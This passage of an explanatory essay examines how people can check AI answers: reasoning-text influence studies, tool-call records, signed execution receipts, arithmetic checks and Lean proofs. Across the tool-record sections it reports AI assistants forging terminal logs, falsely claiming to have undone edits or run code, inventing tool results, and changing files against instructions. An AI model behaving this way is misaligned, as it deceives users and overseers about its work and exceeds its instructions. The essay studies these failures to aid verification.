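The average combines very different scores for the two models: 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is further below the 25% expected from guessing than chance would explain. Participants seem to have had ideas about which sentence mattered, and for Qwen those ideas tended to lead them to the wrong one. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference may come from the particular questions and not from how the two models write.

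On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of those 25 (40%). (In the August 2025 revision, Levy and colleagues still give 42% in the abstract and 40% in the main text, but no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%.) Random picks would get at least 10 of 25 right about 7% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that agreement among readers indicates influence.

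### What deleting a sentence measures

In the sprint problem, one of the study's own examples, the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four marked sentences were an opening remark about James doing sprints, a restatement of the problem, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and "First, let's understand the components here." The third was the influential one, although the restatement is the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without the third sentence, the model began a different sentence, about what it should find first.

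Deleting the restatement probably made no difference because the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem itself. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed the model's next step from listing a fact to making a plan. This probably wouldn't have changed the final answer to such an easy problem, but the test covered only the next sentence.

Some other influential sentences seem even less connected to the calculation. In a problem about discounted glasses, DeepSeek-R1 correctly worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Participants most often chose the line that calculated the discounted price, but the influential sentence was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. Perhaps a chatty opening makes a chatty self-question more likely later. If so, the deletion is evidence about the model's style, not about how it got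 $64.

Even when participants correctly identified the influential sentence, deleting it didn't always change the result. In a problem about a dance class, most of them correctly picked "Let me calculate 25% of 16" as the influence on "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without that sentence, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25, which also gives 4.

The method may also exaggerate small effects. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 51% and another 49%. A deletion that shifts each probability by two points will swap them, and because the model always writes the most probable continuation, the test will record a complete change of sentence.

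Levy and colleagues' results indicate that people are poor at predicting how a deletion from reasoning text will change a later sentence. Participants knew this was the test, so they can't have failed merely because they defined influence differently. But the results don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that the story people construct from reasoning text "fundamentally diverges from the model's computational process". A reader who believes that the model took the 60 metres from the restatement could be right even if deleting the restatement changes nothing, since the model may have drawn on both copies of the figure.

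Deleting a sentence also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can often reconstruct what the sentence said. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They instead trained the model until it was less likely to produce a particular step, then asked it for an answer with no written reasoning. If the answer changed while answers to other questions mostly stayed the same, they concluded that the step reflected knowledge the model had relied on.

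In tests on four small models, this often changed the answer. The steps that mattered most in these tests did not seem plausible to people, so the mismatch with human intuition isn't limited to studies that delete sentences. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had a second way to reach it.

### Steps that change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step affected the final answer, not just the next sentence. They defined a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability that the model will end with the answer it originally gave:

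$$\text{importance} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

The estimate of each probability was the share of 50 continuations from that point that reached the same answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences beginning "Alternatively, maybe", and both read like routine double-checking. The earlier one suggested a mistake in the problem set-up and had no effect on the probability. The later one uncovered a real error in the coordinates of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

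Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident it had caused a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points. In their main tests, on maths solutions from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 1.8% of steps qualified.

The judges in this study were language models, not people. Each judge read the problem, the full solution and one step, then rated the step's importance. Its score measured how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest. Noise in the measurements limited how high even a perfect judge could score, and the best untrained judge reached only about a ninth of that limit.

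Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in the right answer. Some of the success with wrong answers may come from an easy pattern, since a wrong answer often first appeared in the sentence that announced it.

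People might do better or worse than these judges, but someone skimming a correct solution probably couldn't reliably find turning points that a model trained for the task mostly missed.

A step can also be essential to an argument but unimportant in this sense. If a model would reach 540 metres from any point in its text, writing "3 × 3 = 9" doesn't make 540 any more likely, even though the written argument needs that line. Du and colleagues make the same point about the steps in evaluating a logical expression. A reader who picks out 3 × 3 = 9 as the key step therefore hasn't found what changed the model's chances of reaching its answer.

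### Finding planted errors

People can do much better when they are looking for a mistake. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to school maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles.

GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats. In the plainest, it reasoned step by step. In others, it wrote a plan and then carried it out, answered a series of smaller questions, or filled in a general template. Another showed one of five attempts, chosen by majority vote on the answer. In the last, GPT-5 was prompted for an answer but not for reasoning.

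The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Participants chose the step they thought contained an error, or said there was no error or that they couldn't tell. A false alarm meant reporting an error in a solution that had none.

| Format | Errors correctly located | False alarms | People who liked it best |
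|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| Majority of five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Plan, then solve | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Filled-in template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

More people preferred the plan-then-solve format than any other, although participants found far fewer errors with it than with plain steps. Lim and colleagues emphasise this mismatch, but the format's lead over plain steps was only two people. Plain steps also received the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and for how far people would rely on the reasoning, so participants' opinions matched their performance better than the overall preference suggests.

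The percentages come from at most 50 judgments per format, split between faulty and intact solutions, because each person searched for errors in only one problem, once in each format. The false-alarm rates for plain steps and plan-then-solve are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difference in locating errors is larger, and is consistent with participants finding the error 21 times out of 22 with plain steps and 12 times out of 21 with plan-then-solve. Chance variation between participants is unlikely to explain this difference. But the researchers planted only six errors in each format, so most of the gap could come from two or three errors that happened to be hard to see in the plan-then-solve solutions.

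The experiment can't show that plain steps are better than plans in general, because the formats differed in more than layout. Each format had its own prompt, which could change the solution's length, wording and detail, and direct answers gave readers less working to search. GPT-5 also wrote all the solutions, and another model's plans might be easier to check.

The task was also easier than checking a typical reasoning text. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, while those Du and colleagues collected from a model in thinking mode had hundreds, sometimes more than a thousand. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and because they saw the same problem six times, they could compare a faulty solution with an intact one. A chatbot user who has seen one long answer and has no particular reason to doubt it would probably find fewer mistakes.

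Even in these short solutions, participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.30 for plain steps and between 0.11 and 0.37 across all six formats. Participants who chose different steps can't all have been right, but we can't tell who was because the researchers did not measure which steps had actually influenced GPT-5.

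### Checking an argument and tracing its origin

The 95.5% and the 29% come from different people reading different texts, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder one skill is than the other. There is still good reason to expect a gap. Someone checking an argument can compare each step with the problem, the rules of arithmetic or a reference book, which don't depend on the model. Someone tracing where an answer came from needs to know what the model would have written if a step had been different, which the text doesn't show. Researchers find out by deleting sentences, retraining the network or generating 50 continuations from the same point. A person reading a summary in ChatGPT or Claude can't do any of these with the original reasoning text.

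Readable steps still help readers check an answer. A reader who confirms that 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 60 = 540 has good reason to believe that James runs 540 metres, but learns very little about whether the model used those multiplications. Conversely, knowing that "Okay, let's see" influenced a later sentence about the glasses doesn't help a reader decide whether $64 is the right price.

People easily confuse the two kinds of knowledge. In the exam experiment, many thought a different model's explanation showed how the answer was produced.

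A reader who only wants to know how far James runs can just check the multiplication. Whether the model computed this answer or recalled it matters more when the reader is deciding whether to trust the model with a hundred similar problems without checking each one.

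## What a tool-call record shows

The model writes the reasoning text, code blocks and sentences such as "I ran this", while the harness writes the tool-call record. The record is therefore the best evidence most users can get that a program ran, but it provides less information about the answer than people tend to assume.

### One calculation, step by step

Suppose someone asks again what €5,000 will grow to in eight years at 3.5%, and this time the chatbot has a working Python tool. Along with the question, the harness gives the model a description of the tool and the inputs it accepts. The model then generates a request in a fixed format, perhaps like this:

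```
{"tool": "python", "code": "print(round(5000 * 1.035**8, 2))"}
```

Nothing has run yet. The harness recognises the format, passes the code to a Python interpreter and gets back a result:

```
{"status": "ok", "output": "6584.05"}
```

The harness adds this result to the text the model is working from, and the model generates a reply giving the balance as €6,584.05.

| Part | What produces it | Whether a user sees it |
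|---|---|---|
| The request, including the code | The model | Only in a tool panel, if the product has one |
| The output, 6584.05 | The Python interpreter | Only in a tool panel |
| The log entry | The harness | As a panel or a short label, in some products |
| The reply | The model | Always |

Even in a genuine record, then, the model wrote the code.

### Why the panel is better evidence than the sentence

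A model can generate "I ran this" after any answer, but a properly working harness adds an entry to the tool-call record only when it carries out a request. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that a tool call ran than the model's statement is.

Text that only looks like a log doesn't have this advantage. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) drew on 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these, the assistant claimed without evidence to have done something or investigated a problem. In 53, it forged evidence, such as terminal logs. An incident can belong to both groups. The reports come from people who noticed a problem, so the counts can't show how often assistants do this.

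A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, then said it had undone the change and that a comparison of the old and new files showed no differences. According to the developer, the differences were still there. A comparison program would have listed them, but the developer was reading the assistant's description of the program's output.

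Real activity logs can also mix the two kinds of text. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for the user. Magentic-UI displays a plan, a written description of each action, and screenshots. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the system had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A screenshot of the cart would have been better evidence than the description, even though both appear in the same display.

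### What a genuine record leaves open

Even with an accurate record, the savings question could go wrong in several ways, each with a different trace in the log.

| Problem | What the record contains | What the reply gives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program (simple interest) | `5000 * (1 + 0.035 * 8)`, output 6400.0 | €6,400 |
| Wrong data (seven years) | `5000 * 1.035**7`, output 6361.4 after rounding | €6,361.40 |
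| The program failed | An error message or an empty result | Possibly a figure the model made up |
| The reply misreports the result | The right code, output 6584.05 | €6,548.05 |
| The program calculated nothing | `print(6584.05)`, output 6584.05 | €6,584.05 |

In the last row, the answer is right and a program ran, but the program only repeated a number the model had already supplied. The script behind GPT-5.6 Sol's false claim to have verified an equation was much like this. A reader can detect every problem in the table by comparing the record with the question and the reply, but a label that shows only that Python was used would be the same for most of these problems.

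Wrong data can make many more runs go wrong without causing any visible failure. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave models tasks that required simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In some runs, software altered one input in the model's first request before carrying it out, such as changing London to Manchester. Gurram compared each of these runs with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Over 1,085 pairs, 52.4% of the unaltered runs went wrong, compared with 74.5% of the altered ones. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls was rejected as invalid, the shares were 26.3% and 71.0%.

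The models rarely corrected the mistake by repeating the call with the right input. A tool panel would have shown a call that completed normally, and the only clue would have been the word "Manchester" in a record about London. The problem was also hard to detect from the answers. When three language models graded the same runs by comparing each answer with a short description of the task, they found that errors rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

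### Answers written before the tool could run

Models also report results from tools that never ran, even when they have working tools. Gurram tested 13 models and, in the runs with an altered input, counted how often each reported a tool result it had not received. The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The altered inputs don't explain these cases, because a model that made no call had no input to alter. The true rates are probably higher, since Gurram identified the cases with a fixed set of rules that missed about a third of those a language-model judge flagged.

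The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written its request and its final answer together. Asked about the weather in London, for example, a model would write a line requesting the forecast and then, without waiting for the result, a final answer containing a temperature. The harness looked for a final answer first, and when it found one, it ended the run without carrying out the request.

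The model and the harness together caused this. The model supplied a temperature it had no data for, and the harness let it continue past the request and then accepted the answer. A harness that stopped the model after each request, or rejected answers that followed an unexecuted request, would have prevented much of this. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% when it used native function calling, a built-in format for tool requests. The 42.5% therefore does not reliably predict how Hermes would behave in another product, and most of the 13 models are now old.

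The 0% scores also require careful interpretation. GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs, so it could not fabricate in the sense Gurram measured. The measure doesn't cover a model that runs a tool and then misreports the result.

Readers can easily mistake a request the model wrote for a record that the tool ran, particularly when a plausible result follows. The harness's log would have had no entry for any of those 462 requests.

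### When the tool runs but returns nothing useful

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what happens when a tool runs but doesn't supply the answer. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a particular bank account. The harness forced the model to call a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. In one case, the tool returned the balance as "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok".

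A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or declined with a false excuse, such as not being able to access account balances. The main analysis covered the 688 questions that the tool could answer, according to its description. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest replies to 14.10% of them when it was instructed to base its answers on what the tool returned, and to 10.17% without that instruction.

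| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off too early | ok | 3.5% |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool labelled them as errors, but much less accurately when the only sign of failure was in the content. A tool panel would also be most misleading in these unlabelled cases, since a panel that showed only the status would mark all six as successes.

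The 45.3% figure may exaggerate the danger to readers, because Sethi and colleagues counted a reply as fabrication if it repeated the unusable value as the answer. A user who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" will probably realise something went wrong, whereas an invented balance of $4,182.30 is much harder to detect.

When the instructions required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Over 99% of the replies marked FAILED were honest about the failure, so the model's own status line was a useful cue in this setting. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't measure how often the model would wrongly write FAILED after a successful call.

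### Whether people open the record and catch errors

Users often ignore detailed logs. In the second of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether Magentic-UI's answers were correct. They saw a summary of what the system had done, with the full log always available beside it. Only half of them ever used the log's text.

Reading about the process could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the system's steps, compared with 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the system's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, people who accepted wrong answers often cited the process, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart can show that the system visited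 the right website without showing that it misread the page.

The researchers then built a display that combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the log, and tested it on 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they caught one, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The new display put green ticks next to requirements the system had marked as met, including some it had not met, which may have contributed to the higher confidence.

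An accurate record can also give people too much confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. A panel showed whether the agent's code passed automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In two of each person's six tasks, the code passed the checks despite containing an error.

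Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", where "both" meant the panel's checks and some other test cases. Similarly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) lists treating test results as guarantees of correct code among the shortcuts professional developers use when an agent's code is difficult to review.

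In 65 of the 71 tasks in the coding experiment, participants tried to check the code beyond running the required checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the error. For example, one program ignored refunds it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the error, but they didn't recognise what it meant.

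Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study of four software engineers whose engagement also declined as a task went on.

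People may respond better to a plain statement that evidence is missing. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 online workers which of two answers to a question they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful notes about each answer's sources or coverage. Some notes stated that an answer had no traceable origin. Workers preferred the more reliable answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. Only the notes changed, so some workers may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The experiment concerned sources, not programs, but it would be worth testing whether a notice such as "No program ran for this answer" has a similar effect.

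### What a signed receipt would prove

People or software with edit access can falsify an ordinary log, so several projects propose execution receipts, which are cryptographically signed log entries. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the harness runs the tool and records its name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The harness then signs this record with a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

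Software can then compare the reply with the receipts. For example, it can detect that the model reported five messages when an email search returned three. On 1,800 artificial examples in four languages, Basu's system caught 91% of the planted errors, including 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free examples. Errors in practice may be subtler than planted ones.

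A valid receipt would prove that whoever holds the key recorded a particular call and its output, and that nobody without the key has altered the signed details since. For the savings question, it would rule out that the model had invented the run. It wouldn't show that compound interest was the right formula, because a receipt for the simple-interest program would be just as valid. Basu acknowledges that a receipt can't show whether the tool returned bad data or the model reasoned badly from good data.

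A receipt's design affects how much it can show. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system whose receipts record separately whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded. These receipts would distinguish a request that never ran from one that ran and failed, but a corrupted balance with a status of "ok" could still pass as a success. The system provides no way to sign the model's own prose.

A genuine receipt can also appear next to the wrong claim. The receipt for a balance calculated at 3.5% might sit beside a sentence about 4.5%, and both would look normal. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose tying each receipt to the exact claim in the answer, the source text that supports it and the steps that produced it, so that software can detect such a mismatch.

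If the harness signs the record, users still have to trust the company that runs the harness. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the outside service receiving the request sign instead. When an AI agent books a flight, for example, the airline would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent's operator couldn't forge the receipt without the airline's signing key.

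The scheme would help less with arithmetic, because a company that runs both the chatbot and its Python environment would be signing for its own tool. It has other gaps too. An agent that contacts no outside service leaves no receipts, a dishonest service could sign a false one, and a log could return only some of the receipts it holds. According to Figuera, no services had adopted the scheme by May 2026.

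Existing products offer less than this. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing individual calls, and that OpenAI checks the format of tool requests but doesn't sign them. It counts Anthropic among the providers that offer signing, because Anthropic signs Claude's thinking. That signature lets Anthropic's servers confirm that Claude generated the text, but not that a program ran.

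## Checks on a result and on how it was produced

Readers can also test an answer without relying on anything the chatbot displays. They compare the answer with the question, so smooth wording or a convincing code block can't affect the outcome. Most of these checks test whether the answer is right, and only a few reveal anything about how it was produced.

### Remainders

Suppose one chatbot gives 4,827 × 6,593 as 31,824,411 and another gives 31,842,411. Only the first is right, but both answers have eight digits, begin with 318 and end with 411. A rough estimate doesn't show which is right either, because 4,800 × 6,600 is 31,680,000 and both answers are about half a percent higher.

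Casting out nines is an old method that compares remainders after division by 9, which a reader can find by adding up a number's digits. The digits of 4,827 add up to 21, which leaves a remainder of 3, and those of 6,593 add up to 23, which leaves 5. Since 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 6, the correct product must also leave 6. Both answers pass, because the digits of each add up to 24, which leaves 6. The method can never detect this kind of error, because the wrong answer has the same digits as the right one in a different order.

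Remainders after division by 11 do separate the two answers. The reader can find them by alternately adding and subtracting digits, starting from the right. For 4,827, this gives 7 − 2 + 8 − 4 = 9. For 6,593, it gives 3 − 9 + 5 − 6 = −7, and adding 11 makes this 4. The product of these remainders is 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves 3 when divided by 11, so the correct answer must also leave 3.

| Number | Remainder after dividing by 9 | Remainder after dividing by 11 |
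|---|---|---|
| 4,827 | 3 | 9 |
| 6,593 | 5 | 4 |
| What the product must leave | 6 | 3 |
| 31,824,411 (right) | 6 | 3 |
| 31,842,411 (wrong) | 6 | 7 |
| 31,428,411 (wrong) | 6 | 3 |

The last row shows an error that passes both checks, because it swaps two digits that are two places apart.

A right answer always passes both checks. If wrong answers were random, about 1 in 9 would pass the first check and 1 in 99 would pass both. A reader who was 50% confident at the start could then be 90% confident after an answer passed the first check and 99% confident after it passed both. Real mistakes aren't random, so these figures are only a guide. For example, a right answer with two different neighbouring digits swapped always passes the first check and fails the second.

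Checking remainders tests only whether the product is correct, not how the model got it. But the model is unlikely to have recalled a product of this size, so if the answer is right, the model probably computed it somehow.

### Putting the answer back into the question

Some answers are easy to test by working backwards. In the savings example, dividing €6,584.05 by €5,000 gives about 1.3168, which should be 1.035 to the eighth power. Pressing a calculator's square-root key three times takes the eighth root and gives 1.035, so the balance is right. The same steps turn the simple-interest answer of €6,400 into about 1.0313, which would mean a rate of 3.13% instead of 3.5%.

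This check can miss an incomplete answer. If someone asks which numbers satisfy x² + 12 = 7x and the chatbot answers 3, substituting 3 makes both sides 21, so 3 is a solution. But 4 is also a solution, and the substitution doesn't show that.

A reader also has to test every condition in the question. The two sums in the chat logs do add up to 389, but each uses at least one number that isn't on the user's list, which a reader who only redoes the addition would miss. That error was also a clue to how the sums were produced, whereas a passed check rarely shows how a result was produced.

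### Running the code again

Running a chatbot's code shows whether it produces the output the chatbot reported. If it doesn't, the reported output probably didn't come from that code, although random numbers or different data or software can also cause a mismatch. A match is weaker evidence of where the output came from, because models can often predict what simple code will print.

A match doesn't show that the answer is right either. A script that uses simple interest will return €6,400 on any computer. To test whether the answer is right, a reader has to check that the formula fits the question or write a second program independently. Unfamiliar code can also do damage, so it is safer to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't reach the user's files.

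### Changing the numbers

A reader can test for a remembered answer by changing the question so that the old answer no longer fits. If the chatbot gives 31,824,411 for 4,827 × 6,593, the reader can open a new conversation and ask for 4,829 × 6,593. The new product should be larger by 2 × 6,593, or 13,186, which makes it 31,837,597. If the difference is anything else, at least one of the answers is wrong.

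Asking the model to multiply different numbers is the only one of these everyday checks that directly tests whether it has a procedure that works on new inputs. But a model that can calculate the new product may still have recalled the old one. The test also doesn't show whether the model used the steps it printed.

Researchers use the same idea on a larger scale. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes changing exactly one number in a problem, because a model relying on memory may repeat the original answer. *GeoLaux* (2025) reports changing the numbers in 159 geometry problems. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and they almost never gave the old answers, which is good evidence against memorisation.

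A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in school maths problems while keeping the same calculation and avoiding large numbers. The accuracy of three models fell by between 12 and 26 percentage points on the GSM8K problems, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of shorter, more regular problems.

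The drop on GSM8K may not be due to memorization. Barker and colleagues started from problems a model had already answered correctly, and a model that solves a problem only some of the time may fail a second attempt even with the same numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints, which could make the problem harder. Repeating the old answer is therefore better evidence of memorization than making a new mistake.

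In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. On a test released after the model, those figures were 0% and 2%.

In one example, a related model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote out working and correctly answered 7. The working therefore didn't show that the problem was new to the model. The test is stronger evidence that the model had memorized the question than that it had memorized the answer, since it may have recalled the question and then solved it.

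To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that did not exist when the models were trained. The Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if the models were calculating and each step added a chance of error.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The strongest check on a mathematical answer is a formal proof that a computer can verify. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013, is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it reduces the need for repeated manual checking. This line states the running example and proves it:

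```
example : 4827 * 6593 = 31824411 := by rfl
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. Here the proof has Lean evaluate both sides and confirm that they are equal. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and theorems already in use. If the line gave 31842411, Lean would reject it.

Lean would also accept a proof that 4,827 × 6,539 is 31,563,753, because that is true. If the user had asked for 4,827 × 6,593, the proof would still be valid but would answer the wrong question. Lean's reference manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. Someone who understands the original question has to compare the formal statement with that question.

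Small details can change what a statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

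Lean has its own surface cue, a pair of blue ticks beside a proved theorem. The ticks can appear even when the theorem depends on another result whose proof is unfinished. A user can detect this by asking Lean to list every axiom the theorem relies on, since an unfinished proof appears there as an extra axiom.

The reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. In the strictest check it describes, a person writes the intended statement in a trusted file. A tool called Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The user still has to trust the checking software and the person who wrote the statement.

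These checks can work on very large proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

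None of this required knowing how Alpöge had found the proof. According to the certification, later work will explain the proof's new ideas, so mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true before they understood why. A formal proof records a chain of reasoning that leads to the result, but the final file omits any guesses or dead ends in the search for it.

### The 722 manuscripts

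In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

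That pattern is weak evidence that the code made a difference. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean will not accept a formal proof if a sign error breaks one of its steps, however convincing the written version looks.

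But a paper's Lean code may not prove its main claim. Of 290 results with code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered that paper's main result.

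As of 12 November, nobody had systematically checked the statements and code for many of the other manuscripts. Xena had no reason to expect those checks to fail.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

The easiest way to check a single product is to redo the multiplication on a calculator, which is quicker than doing two remainder checks. Checking saves more effort when an answer is harder to find than to recognise. Finding a combination of eleven numbers that adds up to 389 could take many attempts, but checking one only requires adding it up and making sure each number is on the list.

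Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions when they let people check the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. This check can only confirm that a route exists, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one.

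The right explanation also depends on the question. If the AI says which of a maze's three exits is nearest, showing a route to that exit is little help, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though they did not test this.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, which records whether people working with an AI did better than either could alone. The teams did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made checking possible. In the other 24 cases, the teams did better in only three, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, so the table is not an independent test.

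Checking also depends on what the reader knows. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem-solving, which found that people who can't solve a problem still need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. Most participants in the exam experiment probably didn't know enough, which may be why explanations helped them so little.

A computer can check a formal proof, but judging the statement being proved takes a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Anyone with a powerful enough machine can run the checker, though a large proof can require more memory than a personal computer has. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and compiling the code took a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

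Once the code compiles, checking a proof can be quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Reading a theorem's statement can take much longer. For an AI-generated proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, the definitions behind the statement run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

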